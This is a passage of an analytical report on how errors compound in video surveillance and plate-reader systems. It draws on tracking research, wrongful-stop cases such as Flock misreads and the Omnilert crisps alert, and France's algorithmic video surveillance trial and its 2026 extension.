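When thousands of agencies share records, they spread mistakes along with correct sightings. Errors also accumulate when software works in stages, makes millions of decisions about rare events, or compares each passer-by with a long list, and when a buyer uses it for an untested task. Much of the arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another no more or less likely. In real footage, errors are often not independent, which sometimes works in the buyer's favour.

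### Chains of stages

Suppose a shop wants to find every sighting of the man in the red jacket. The software has to detect him, track him, link him to a second camera and label his jacket correctly. In this invented example, the stages succeed 95%, 90%, 90% and 85% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four succeed is the product of the four rates:

P = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.65

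The system fails for about one visitor in three, even though its weakest stage works 85% of the time and the vendor could truthfully advertise a 95% accurate detector.

Failures are rarely independent. A dim corridor, for example, makes detection, tracking and colour labelling harder at once. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they all fall on the same 15% of visitors and the chain succeeds 85% of the time. If they never overlap, they affect 40% of visitors and the chain succeeds 60% of the time. Because failures tend to occur together, the 65% estimate, which assumes independence, is probably too low.

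Multiplying the stages' success rates also assumes that no stage can repair an earlier mistake. A tracker can often follow the man through a few frames in which the detector missed him. If later processing repaired half the failures of the first three stages, the chain would succeed about 75% of the time.

Correlation does more harm when a system relies on repetition to filter out mistakes. Many products raise an alert only after several frames agree. Suppose that, in any one frame, the software falsely detects a person in 10% of empty scenes. If frames were independent, five false detections in a row would occur in one empty scene in 100,000. But neighbouring frames are almost identical. If a fifth of the false detections come from something fixed, such as a reflection or a coat on a hook, about 2% of empty scenes will produce five in a row, which is 2,000 times the independent estimate.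 For the same reason, a vendor learns much less from testing 1,000 consecutive frames from one camera than from testing 1,000 separate scenes.

### Lost identities

Tracking is especially prone to accumulating errors because the tracker uses its results from the previous frame to process each new one. An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives the same person a new track number. In a shop, this can split one visit into two or add the rest of someone's route to a stranger's record.

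A common tracking score, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), largely hides such errors. *FaceQSORT* (2025), a paper on tracking faces, explains how researchers calculate it:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity switches) ÷ (true objects), with each term summed over all frames

Suppose ten people stay in view for 1,000 frames, which gives 10,000 true objects. Ten identity switches would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points, even if all ten records were wrong for half the video. *FaceQSORT* notes that a person tracked correctly for 90% of the time can get the same score as one tracked correctly for 60%, if both tracks contain the same number of switches. The newer measures IDF1 and HOTA account for how long each identity stays correct.

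Many recent trackers carry a running description of each target from frame to frame. This helps them recognise someone who reappears from behind a pillar, but a bad update can affect later frames. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) examined these updates just before identity switches and proposed a way to adjust them while the tracker runs, without retraining it. The adjustment improved HOTA in all nine settings tested on difficult footage.

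Better detection alone would not prevent identity errors. *WaspMOT* (2026) gave five trackers the correct position of every insect in long recordings of tiny parasitic wasps, and the trackers still struggled to keep identities consistent. This is a harder test than tracking shoppers, who look less alike, but it may be a fair one for a warehouse where everybody wears the same uniform. The results consistently improved with a simple extra step that joined broken tracks by position.

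Some identity errors are brief. *FC-Track* (2026) measured how long identity switches lasted in MOT17, a standard set of test videos, and classed those longer than ten frames (a third of a second at 30 frames per second) as long-term. With the paper's correction step, 29.55% of the remaining switches were long-term, a smaller share than with any other tracker in the comparison. The tracker recovered from the other 70% or so within ten frames, which is good evidence that errors do not always grow as they pass through a system.

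A tracking system cannot re-identify a person once it has discarded its record of them. *Online Multi-Camera 3D Tracking via ID Prediction over Recurrent Sparse Queries* (2026) describes a system that tracks people, vehicles and robots across several cameras. Most of its remaining errors concerned identity rather than position. It mixed up people who came within a metre of each other, though usually only briefly. It also kept only 29 frames of history, so anything it lost for longer got a new number when it reappeared. A shop using such a system to count visitors would then count the same person twice, and a guard following a suspected thief would lose track of them.

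### Long video and vision-language models

An early mistake by a vision-language model can also affect a later answer. *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (2025) measured how often models described actions or objects that were not in the video. It grouped the test videos by length (under two minutes, two to ten minutes, and over ten minutes). The rate of invented content rose with video length and with the number of frames per second the models received.

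The length comparison alone is weak evidence, since longer videos may have harder questions. The researchers therefore added noise to different parts of the same videos. Noise in the first 10% of frames accounted for 76.7% of the invented behaviour, noise in the middle frames for 42%, and noise in the final frames for almost none. The first two figures total more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of one total. But the decline from early to late frames supports what the paper calls a snowball effect, in which an early misreading influences how the model interprets the rest.

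Some stages of such a system also matter much more than others. *Beneath the Scores* (2026) tested three systems that first choose a part of a long video and then answer a question about it. Giving them the correct segment instead of a random one of the same length raised accuracy by 16.6 to 17.9 percentage points. Removing or replacing half the frames within the correct segment changed accuracy by at most about five points. If a guard asks when somebody left a rucksack, choosing the wrong hour of footage is much more likely to cause a wrong answer than blurred frames in the right hour.

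Longer video does not necessarily make a system much less accurate. *VideoAtlas* (2026) extended two question sets to ten hours of video each. Its own method has a model search the frames directly. With a Gemini model, this method's accuracy fell by 1.9% on one set and 7.1% on the other. A method that first turned the video into captions lost only 0.3% on the set with subtitles, but 28.2% on the set without them. Security footage rarely has subtitles, so the 28.2% loss better indicates how a caption-based product would perform. The failures the researchers inspected included misread images and cases where the system stopped searching despite contradictory evidence.

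A correct answer does not always show that a model understood the video. *Video-HolmesV2* (2026) describes how Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, correctly answered a question about a television drama by recalling the plot from its training data. Security footage has no known plot to recall, so scores on films and television may overstate how well a model performs on security cameras.

Models are improving. *MESH* (2025) found that InternVL2.5 invented fewer details about a scene's setting than earlier models such as Video-LLaVA. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so current products probably make fewer such mistakes than the models in the 2025 studies. But progress is uneven, and *MESH* also found that further training on long videos made one model's results worse.

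### Rare events on many cameras

A very low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alerts. If software makes n decisions a day with a false positive rate of f, and T of its alerts are correct, then:

False alerts = f × n

Precision = T ÷ (T + f × n)

A hypothetical system checks 1,000 cameras for weapons once a minute, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. It makes 1.44 million decisions a day and raises 144 false alerts. If it also raises four true alerts, its precision is 4 out of 148, or 2.7%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be 36 times lower.

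Correlation between errors affects how the false alerts are spread, but not the average of 144. One badly placed mirror could trigger an alert every minute and produce all 144 in less than two and a half hours. The operator could stop that by moving the camera or merging repeated alerts, whereas 144 unrelated mistakes on different cameras would have no single fix.

Large numbers of alerts can also lead police to miss real events. *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, an article on the motoring site Guessing Headlights, relays a report by the police in Oakland, California. In 2025 the city's Flock cameras produced more than 1.09 million alerts, or about 3,000 a day, for plates on hot lists, which are police watchlists of vehicles. Officers left certain stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because they lacked the staff to respond. The alerts the cameras produced were not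 necessarily false, and one stolen car that passes 20 cameras can trigger 20 of them. But if nobody sees an alert about a stolen car, the effect is the same as if the camera had missed the car.

### Large watchlists

Each face that a system compares with a watchlist has as many chances of a false match as the list has entries. If f is the chance of a false match with any one entry, and the list has N entries, the chance of at least one false match is:

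1 − (1 − f)^N

If a face recognition system has a hypothetical false match rate of one in a million per comparison, checking a passer-by against a list of 10,000 faces has about a 1% chance of producing a false match. A station with 50,000 passengers a day would then produce about 500 false matches a day. With a million faces on the list, the chance per passer-by rises to 63%.

The independence assumption matters little for short lists, because the true chance can never exceed f × N, which is also 1% here. But if several listed people look alike, the false matches fall on fewer passers-by, and a commuter who resembles one of them may trigger an alert every morning. f also varies with the threshold, image quality and demographic group.

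With plate readers, a misread plate leads to a stop only if the wrong characters happen to match a listed vehicle, and most do not. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) infers more than a billion inaccurate readings a month from Flock's 20 billion monthly reads and its claim that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 passing plates. That inference is too strong, since some of the other seven plates may go unread rather than misread.

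Such matches can still outnumber the correct ones because listed cars are rare. Flock sent police in Roseville, California, 1,427 alerts over two years about cars that were supposedly stolen or used in a felony. According to the Institute for Justice, the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of these alerts, or roughly ten a week. Some officers make the problem worse by entering several versions of one plate to allow for misreadings. This helps them find the car they want, but it also adds plates that may belong to other people.

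A search by description is much more likely to produce a false match than a search by plate. In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They had no plate number, so they used a Flock function that matches a car's make, model, colour and other features. It found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

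### Errors that stay in the system

A reader can work perfectly and still produce a false alert if the watchlist is wrong. The number of outdated entries on a list depends on how many appear each day and how long each one stays:

Outdated entries = new outdated entries per day × average days until removal

In another invented example, police recover 20 stolen cars a day and take five days to remove each plate from the list. At any time, about 100 lawful owners are driving cars still listed as stolen. If each car passes three plate readers a day, the system raises about 300 false alerts a day. Adding cameras increases that number even if the list gains no new errors.

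Los Angeles provides a real example. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* covered August and September 2025, when the department's cameras recorded more than 210.5 million reads. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports its main findings:

| Los Angeles police, August and September 2025 | Number |
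|---|---|
| Plate reads | More than 210.5 million |
| Different plates tracked through hot lists | 5,911 |
| Plates on which police took no action | 4,575 |
| Stolen cars recovered | 337 |
| Arrests | 74 |
| Alerts with a correct plate match but a car that was not stolen | 161 |

The 161 false alerts amount to about one for every 1.3 million reads, but roughly one for every two cars recovered. In many cases the plate had stayed on a hot list after police had recovered the car. The department blamed other police forces and vehicle owners for delays in clearing the records. 404 Media describes all 161 as people whom police pulled over, but in the passage it quotes from the review the 161 are alerts, some of which officers may have resolved without a stop.

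Copying makes an error harder to remove. Suppose 50 agencies each hold a copy of a wrong entry, and each has a 98% chance of deleting it after a correction. If they act independently, the chance that every copy is deleted is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Agencies that query one central list avoid this problem, but they all depend on whoever controls it.

Joel Feder, a car reviewer, was driving a borrowed Range Rover in Minnesota in 2026 when four police cars surrounded him in a car park. Officers told him that the plate had been reported stolen and that they had been tracking him for days through Flock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock cameras mistakenly track car reviewer over 'stolen' tags*. A police department in California had entered the plate. Each sighting accurately recorded where the car had been, so more sightings only strengthened the officers' mistaken belief that the plate was stolen.

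In Colorado, a clerk confused two similar plates, which led police to stop Kyle Dausman repeatedly. Local police could not remove the entry because it was in a state database, according to Landes's *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops*. Officers at each stop could clear him, but the next camera would still trigger an alert. A database error also led police to stop Amber Newell at gunpoint on a Milwaukee-area motorway, and she lost two jobs as a result, according to FOX 13 News Utah's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026).

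### Accuracy after a change of use

An accuracy figure applies only to the task, type of place and threshold for which it was measured. Function creep usually changes at least one of these, while the product brochure still lists the original figure.

A change of task can expose errors that the original use concealed. Suppose a traffic camera films 10,000 cars in a day, and the software misses 500 of them and records 480 that do not exist, for instance by counting a lorry and its trailer separately. Its total is 9,980, an error of 0.2%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. That is excellent for planning a junction. But if police use the same records to establish whether a particular car passed, the software has missed one car in twenty, and almost one record in twenty is false. The same reasoning applies wherever data collected to produce a total is later used as a record of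 individuals.

A model's accuracy can depend on where it is used, even when the task stays the same. *Online Multi-Camera 3D Tracking via ID Prediction over Recurrent Sparse Queries* compared two computer-generated scenes with the same layout, people and objects but a different visual appearance. A pretrained model's detection score fell from 49.38 in one to 10.33 in the other. Real buildings seldom change this much overnight, but a vendor's test site and a customer's loading bay can differ in layout and camera angle as well as appearance.

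The detection threshold may also be wrong for the new purpose. A shop that counts visitors can choose a setting at which misses and false detections roughly balance. A guard who must challenge the person on the screen needs far fewer false detections, and a search for a missing child needs far fewer misses. A system put to a new use therefore needs a new threshold and a new test.

Van Rest warned in 2015 that video analytics is much less likely to have the desired effect if organisations add it at the end of a system's design. Adding new functions to old cameras is an extreme case, because the cameras may be decades old and were positioned for another purpose.

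### Human review as the last stage

Vendors and police often answer these objections by pointing out that a person checks each alert. If a reviewer rejects 95% of the 144 false weapon alerts and accepts 95% of the four true ones, about seven false alerts and 3.8 true ones remain, and precision rises from 2.7% to about 35%. But this assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. A reviewer who looks at the same blurred picture is likely to be fooled by some of the same shapes.

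Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches footage from existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. The school system says the software covers more than 7,000 cameras, while the state's education inspector general counted 9,500. Omnilert's staff check its detections first, and school safety officials then decide whether to call the police.

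On 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a student who was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert's staff passed the alert on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sends the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a police representative review the pictures and cancel the alert.
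- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local police station.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Officers arrived with guns drawn. Allen and three friends say the officers ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The four sued Omnilert, the county and several officials on 17 November 2026, according to *Omnilert Litigation* by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Omnilert has maintained that the system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review.

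Officials correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the cancellation did not reach the principal, who already had the picture. Fifteen people had received the notification, five in the school system and ten in the police. The school system says that it sent copies to other staff only to keep them informed. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The Banner reported the inspector general's finding that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the separate cancellation message. The police station then received a report of a person with a weapon, although the responsible officials had already decided that there was no weapon. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that officers at the scene also doubted the alert.

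Sending an alert to more people can therefore increase the risk of a wrongful stop. If ten people receive an alert that someone else later cancels, and each has a 2% chance of acting on it anyway, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. These numbers are invented, but the formula is the same one used for the watchlist. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training executive staff and police twice a year. Investigators heard that principals had received training before the system went live, but could not verify this because they received no attendance logs.

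Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that it forwarded to the school system from November 2023 to November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The rest included replica weapons and objects that deserved a closer look, so some were useful alerts. Matthews (2026) explained in *What is Omnilalert?* that the inspector general's figures therefore do not quite support the allegation in the students' lawsuit that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false positives. If both shares apply to the same period, fewer than four in every 10,000 of the software's detections required a call to the police.

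According to the lawsuit, the software gave Allen's crisps a 90% probability of being a firearm. If that figure were a reliable probability, nine out of ten detections with that score would be guns. Given the system's record, that is very hard to believe unless nearly all the other forwarded alerts scored far lower. The score measures how closely an image resembles the software's training examples, and a high one can mislead a reviewer who reads it as the chance that a student is armed.

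Reviewers also cannot correct the software's missed detections, because they never see them. In January 2025 a student shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. The school used Omnilert's gun detection software. An injured student's lawsuit alleges that the software was running but did not detect the handgun before the shooting. It also alleges that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit detection. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

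Police who use plate readers usually also have a rule that officers review alerts. Los Angeles requires officers to try to verify an alert before they stop a car, but 404 Media reports that they often do not. Officers frequently treat these alerts as grounds for a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup, air support and a supervisor, and order the driver out of the car.

The Institute for Justice analysed 27 cases since 2018 in which fixed plate readers contributed to a wrongful stop or arrest, and it has since listed more. Officers pointed guns at people in nearly two-thirds of the 27. That share probably overstates the danger of a typical wrong stop, because the cases come from press reports and court records, which are more likely to include frightening stops. Data from Oak Park, Illinois, are better evidence of how often stops go wrong, because the Oak Park Citizen Police Oversight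 Committee (2024) received monthly reports of every stop prompted by the village's eight cameras. According to the Institute for Justice, police released the driver because of a data problem in at least a third of those stops in a typical reporting period.

Machine misreads caused about a third of the Institute's 27 cases. In Toledo, Ohio, a camera read a 7 on a license plate as a 2, and officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. An officer who compares the photograph with the plate on the list can catch this kind of error before the stop.

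Comparing a plate with the hot list doesn't help when the list itself is wrong. In 2018 a license plate reader correctly identified a rental car that Brian Hofer was driving in California. Police had already recovered the car after a theft, but nobody had taken it off the hot list, and officers held Hofer and his brother at gunpoint. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* includes his case among more than a dozen that its reporters verified. The car's plate matched the list exactly, so the officers could have found the mistake beforehand only by checking whether the theft report was still current.

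## France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance

Most public evidence about errors in deployed systems comes from lawsuits, search logs and vendors' own claims. France has more systematic evidence from a temporary trial of video understanding systems at large events. Its Parliament allowed the trial in 2023, restricted what the software could do, and required an evaluation by a committee with an independent chair. The Comité d'évaluation's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), counts correct and false alerts by operator and type of event, and records what the operators wanted to do with the software next.

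Towns and transport companies had been trying out such software. The Conseil d'État agreed with CNIL that only a law could authorise it. After security problems at the 2022 Champions League football final near Paris, a government envoy and two Senate committees recommended passing a law in time for the 2024 Olympics.

### A narrow permission

Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 covered live footage only and expired on 31 March 2025. Its sole purpose was the security of sporting, recreational and cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people. Operators could analyse cameras at the venue, around it and on the public transport serving it. A decree that August listed the eight events the software could detect:

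- abandoned objects;
- the presence or use of weapons;
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way;
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- crowd movements;
- too many people in one place;
- fires.

The law blocked most of the ways such a system could come to be used to trace people. Nobody could use it to search recordings for a suspect. The software could not process biometric data, recognise faces or connect to other databases. It could report an abandoned bag but not look for the owner. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about a person. The prefect had to authorise each use, for a month at most. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews laws before they take effect, upheld the article in May 2023 because of these safeguards. It added that a prefect must end an authorisation immediately once the reasons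 for it no longer apply, whereas the text had only allowed the prefect to do so.

The Interior Ministry restricted the trial more than the law required, excluding drones and software that keeps learning from the footage it processes. The Paris police, the metro operator RATP and the city of Cannes ran the analysis on dedicated servers, separate from their ordinary video systems. In Cannes the server had no outside connection, so the vendor's staff had to maintain it on site.

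These limits did stop some repurposing. RATP and the national rail company SNCF cancelled tests planned for 2024 under a European project because the project's software looked for a bag's owner by clothing colour and general shape. During the Olympics, fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes were damaged on three nights in a row, and the Paris police considered using algorithmic video surveillance to detect when the culprit approached. The link to a sporting event was too indirect for the law, and the permit and public notices would have taken too long. Officers instead watched the recordings and found that a marten had caused the damage.

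### Choosing the software

The ministry had only a few months to choose suppliers, so it ran one national tender for all the operators. Bidders' products had to detect intrusions, crowd movements and excessive density. Detecting abandoned objects, weapons, falls and fires was optional. The national testing laboratory, LNE, tested five competing products in two rounds on footage the ministry had made for the purpose. Price counted for 40% of the final score and detection performance in the tests for about 37%.

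The contract had three regional lots and one for transport. To get several products tested, the ministry barred any company from coming first in more than one regional lot. This didn't work, because every participating operator except Cannes was in the Paris region. Wintics won both the Paris and transport lots and supplied the police, SNCF and RATP. Videtics supplied Cannes, and no operator used the third winner, ChapsVision, so the evaluation is mostly a test of one product. By January 2025 the state had committed about €886,000 to the contract, and the transport companies and Cannes were to repay their shares.

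The operators first used the software in earnest at a Black Eyes Peas concert on 19 April 2024. By the end of the year they had run it at about 30 events and 70 sites, on about 800 cameras.

### What the operators counted

The operators supplied the figures, and each used its own definitions. The committee was not officially appointed until June 2024, long after the tender had ended, and the Paris police did not tell it about some of the Olympic sites in time. But it visited control rooms before, during and after the Games, and both its independent members and its members from the services that used the technology approved the technical findings.

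The percentages below are shares of alerts that were false, so 78% means a precision of 22%. They are not false positive rates, because nobody counted how often the software correctly raised no alert.

| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | False | Share false | Useful in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 21% | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% | 2 |
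| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 41 | 12% | 1 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 168 | 62% | 21 |
| SNCF, 56 days of operation | Intrusion | 893 | 233 | 26% | – |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 | 10% | – |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong way | 21 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 | 43% | – |

The software was much better at detecting people crossing a line than at detecting abandoned bags. Of SNCF's 270 alerts for abandoned objects, 168 were false, and another 81 correctly reported unattended objects that were cleaning equipment. SNCF judged the remaining 21, or 8%, to be relevant. The committee distinguished false alerts, where the software is wrong about what is there, from alerts where it does what the operator set it to do but the result is of no use.

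SNCF also reported that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. That would require at least 685 correct intrusion alerts during the Games, but SNCF counted only 660 over all 56 days of operation, which appear to include the Games. The true share of correct alerts was probably no higher than 78%.

The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics because, they said, officers were not yet used to the tool. During the Paralympics, 55 of their 431 detections led the control room to take action.

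The trial had its worst start in Cannes, where 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days during the May 2024 film festival. That was about two a minute, day and night, for the single officer on each shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alerts, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. The weapon detector reacted to outstretched arms and to a person scratching their nose, and it missed some of the guns that police officers wore close to the body.

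Results in Cannes improved at later events, after staff had chosen lower, fixed cameras and the vendor had adjusted the settings. Part of the improvement came from raising the alert threshold, which may also have made the software miss more of what it was meant to detect. At the Christmas market, the software recognised soldiers' rifles. Officers went to the scene of only one alert in Cannes, also at the Christmas market, which concerned a blunt katana somebody had won at a fairground stall.

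### Where the false alerts came from

Many of the errors were geometric. A camera turns a three-dimensional platform into a flat picture, in which the head and chest of a person standing safely near the edge can appear to be over the track, and the software reported this as an intrusion. It also reported passengers stepping on and off trains, because it could not separate the outline of the train from the forbidden area around it. The software had trouble counting people packed closely together when the camera was high up, and cameras placed too close did not capture whole bodies.

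Other errors came from changes in the scene. Operators had set up the cameras in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced them to switch some off for a time. At the Gare du Nord, puddles and extra furniture brought in for the Games triggered alerts for abandoned objects. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts of this type, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from reflections, puddles or light. At the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, branches, animals and insects set off the intrusion detector. The fire detector reacted to car headlights, illuminated signs, and fountains at sunrise and sunset.

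Abandonment is also hard to define in terms that software can measure. The system looked for an object with nobody beside it for a set time. It raised a false alert if the owner sat just outside the picture or wore clothes the colour of the wall. It also missed abandoned bags when a stranger stood next to them, because it was not allowed to tell one person from another. The system usually detected bags correctly when the area around them was empty, which is rare in a busy station.

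The most serious mistake was classifying seated or motionless people, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. The totals do not show how often this happened. Someone who sleeps in the same corner of a station every night could repeatedly trigger such alerts, each drawing an operator's attention to them.

The laboratory tests had predicted little of this. Detection depends on how large people appear in the training images, the lighting and the objects around them, and the stations differed from the ministry's test footage in all three respects. Cameras connected over the mobile phone network sometimes could not send enough frames per second for the software to work. Within the trial, results were better in station corridors than in open spaces.

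The legal safeguards that kept the system to its purpose also made it harder to close the gap, and a looser law would probably have made the software more accurate. Operators could run the software only for qualifying events, so they often had just a few days to set it up, and the Paris police at first had less than three. The legal framework did not allow operators to collect footage from their own cameras to retrain the software. SNCF staff could switch off a camera that kept raising false alerts only if a ministry representative was present.

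### Events the software missed

The trial produced very little evidence about recall. To find missed events, someone has to watch the same footage as the software and note what it fails to report. The committee asked several times for checks on a sample of footage, but only some operators carried them out, and only occasionally, citing a lack of time and staff.

SNCF compared its incident reports with the alerts and found no missed event on the cameras and dates it had covered. This is weak evidence that the software missed nothing, because staff report only the incidents they notice. When crowding caused problems at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF found that none of the cameras it had set up to detect crowd density could have captured it.

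At Vaires-sur-Marne the software detected two police patrols entering a closed area. The police did not check whether it had missed other patrols until the committee asked them to, and they found that there had been no others. The committee also wanted staff to test the software by deliberately leaving bags, starting fires or entering closed areas, which would have been an easy way to measure how often it missed such events.

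Operators had also chosen settings that kept alerts rare. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that the software reported none during the Olympics. Some operators reported density only when more than ten people were packed together at over five per square metre. SNCF's 100% precision on density rests on five alerts. A detector that reports only the most obvious crowds will rarely be wrong, but it is unknown how many dangerous crowds it would have missed.

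### The favourable findings

The Comité d'évaluation judged the software's performance broadly satisfactory for intrusions, wrong-way movement and crowd density, and described its operational value as limited but real. The software failed clearly on falls and fires. It confused people on the ground with objects of a similar size, and in Cannes even with the pavement, so the Paris police did not use fall detection in live operation.

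SNCF's best example was a person who walked on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord and climbed under a locomotive. An alert led an operator to spot the person, and police made an arrest further along. SNCF counted seven interventions, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. RATP claimed 62 interventions, but the committee described these as cases that staff passed to the security control room for a further check, only some of which led to an intervention.

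The setting partly explains the low numbers. Police, soldiers and volunteers filled the Olympic sites, and one camera watched a side entrance where officers were already standing. The software was most useful where few people were on the ground, as on the uninhabited island at Vaires-sur-Marne. The committee found it more useful at ordinary events than during the Games.

Abandoned objects are also so disruptive that even a poor detector might be worth having. SNCF sets up a security cordon for about 14,000 of them a year. Finding a bag a few minutes earlier gives staff a better chance of reaching its owner before trains have to stop. One SNCF operator said the false alerts did not bother him, and five of the six video operators surveyed wanted the trial to continue. Neither company measured how many cordons the software prevented.

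The committee concluded that the trial, as it stood, did not infringe public freedoms in its design or operation, and that the operators had broadly followed the required procedures. It was less satisfied with the information given to the public. Operators put up posters with links to further details, but very few people responded, which puzzled the committee. Its conclusions apply to a system that was used only at particular events and did not recognise faces or track individuals.

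Many of the users wanted to loosen those limits:

- RATP asked for the detection of fights, tracking of individuals without biometrics, and permanent authorisation at some sites. One of its staff wanted to find unlicensed street vendors.
- SNCF's video operators suggested automatic searches for people in real time and help with investigations afterwards.
- The Cannes police proposed following number plates and searching for, say, a white lorry or a red car.
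- Paris police officers thought the software might be useful every day and at demonstrations.

Ordinary staff proposed most of these uses, for practical reasons, within months of first using the tool. In September 2024, four months before the evaluation committee reported, the Paris police prefect told a parliamentary committee that he strongly favoured renewing the trial.

### From 2025 to 2030

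Parliament first tried to extend the trial by amending a transport security bill, but the attempt failed on 24 April 2025, when the Conseil constitutionnel ruled that the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). Permission for the trial had already expired on 31 March, so operators had no legal basis for continuing until Parliament passed a new law.

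Parliament later renewed the trial until 2027, with the 2030 Winter Olympics as the justification, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The committee's report gives some support for that reasoning, since in it the government's Olympic delegation had argued that the 2030 Games would involve large, unfenced mountain areas, which resemble Vaires-sur-Marne more than the streets of Paris.

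The next extension came in a wide-ranging law on public order, known as RIPOST from the initials of its French title. When the Sénat (2026) debated the bill in May, the heading of the relevant article explicitly described a longer and wider trial. Parliament adopted the law in July, and the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The court struck out several parts, including a rule allowing police officers to use pseudonyms, whose scope it found too vague, as Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026) reported. The video provision remained in the law as Article 50.

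| | 2023 law | RIPOST, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the trial | 31 March 2025 | 2030 |
| Where | Large events and the transport serving them | Also around buildings and public places exposed to terrorism or serious harm, permanently or in exceptional circumstances |
| Length of a permit | Up to one month | Up to three months, renewable while the threat lasts |

A minister's order will list the buildings, but the government had not published it when La Quadrature du Net wrote in September 2026. The group expected the list to affect towns all over France, since officials had found enough risk at Taylor Swift concerts and a music awards ceremony. It also did not know which companies would supply the software or whether the evaluation committee would continue. It reported no change to the ban on face recognition, and it would have had strong reason to mention one.

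Two other proposals would go further. A senator's bill filed on 12 May 2026 would extend algorithmic video surveillance to general use, according to the Assemblée nationale (2026), the lower house of Parliament. Another proposal would have allowed similar software in supermarkets, to which companies such as Veesion already sell it, but the joint committee of the two houses removed that provision from the RIPOST bill.

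### Is an open extension function creep?

La Quadrature du Net calls the extensions a strategy of small steps that prevents any real public debate. The change is transformative in Koops's sense, because a system that monitored a concert for an evening can now monitor a public building for three months at a time, possibly for years. Parliament also still calls the permission a "trial", although it will have lasted seven years with an interruption, and that label makes a lasting change look provisional.

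The argument is weaker on secrecy. Both houses voted, the article's heading described its purpose, opponents could contest the text, and the constitutional court reviewed the law. By Koops's definition this is authorised expansion, because the people who approved the change had been told that it was one. The 2025 amendment came closer to function creep, since it would have prolonged the trial through a bill about something else. A procedural rule on how Parliament makes laws stopped it, but that rule does not protect against surveillance as such.

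Parliament extended the trial twice without a figure for how many real events the software misses. The evidence is still the 2024 figures, which come from runs of a few days to a few weeks, mostly at heavily policed events and mostly with one vendor's software. Longer permits could improve the results, because the committee found that operators got better with time and careful setup. A new vendor could improve or worsen them. The committee expected the next generation of products to use vision-language models, which it thought would perform very well and be harder to regulate.

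The main risk of function creep now comes from the list of buildings. Parliament has approved a category of places, and ministers will decide which stations, museums or shopping centres belong to it. If ministers add sites by order and prefects renew the permits every three months, a temporary measure could become permanent at a site without anyone voting on that site. The main obstacle would be the 2023 ruling that prefects must end a permit as soon as the reasons for it disappear, if the courts apply it to the new permits. But if a building is exposed "by its nature", the reason for its permit may never disappear.

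## Accuracy across demographic groups

The French evaluators counted false alerts by operator and by type of event, but nobody counted them by the kind of person who triggered them, such as the homeless people the software mistook for abandoned objects. An overall error rate can hide such mistakes, because it can be low even when the system is repeatedly wrong about a small group.

A demographic differential is a difference in error rates between groups defined by, for example, skin colour, sex or age. In a false positive differential, the software reports nonexistent matches or events more often for one group than for another. In a false negative differential, it misses real ones more often for one group than for another. Who is harmed by an error depends on how the software is used. In a search for a thief, a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion, while a miss mostly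 harms the investigators and the victim.

### One threshold, several error rates

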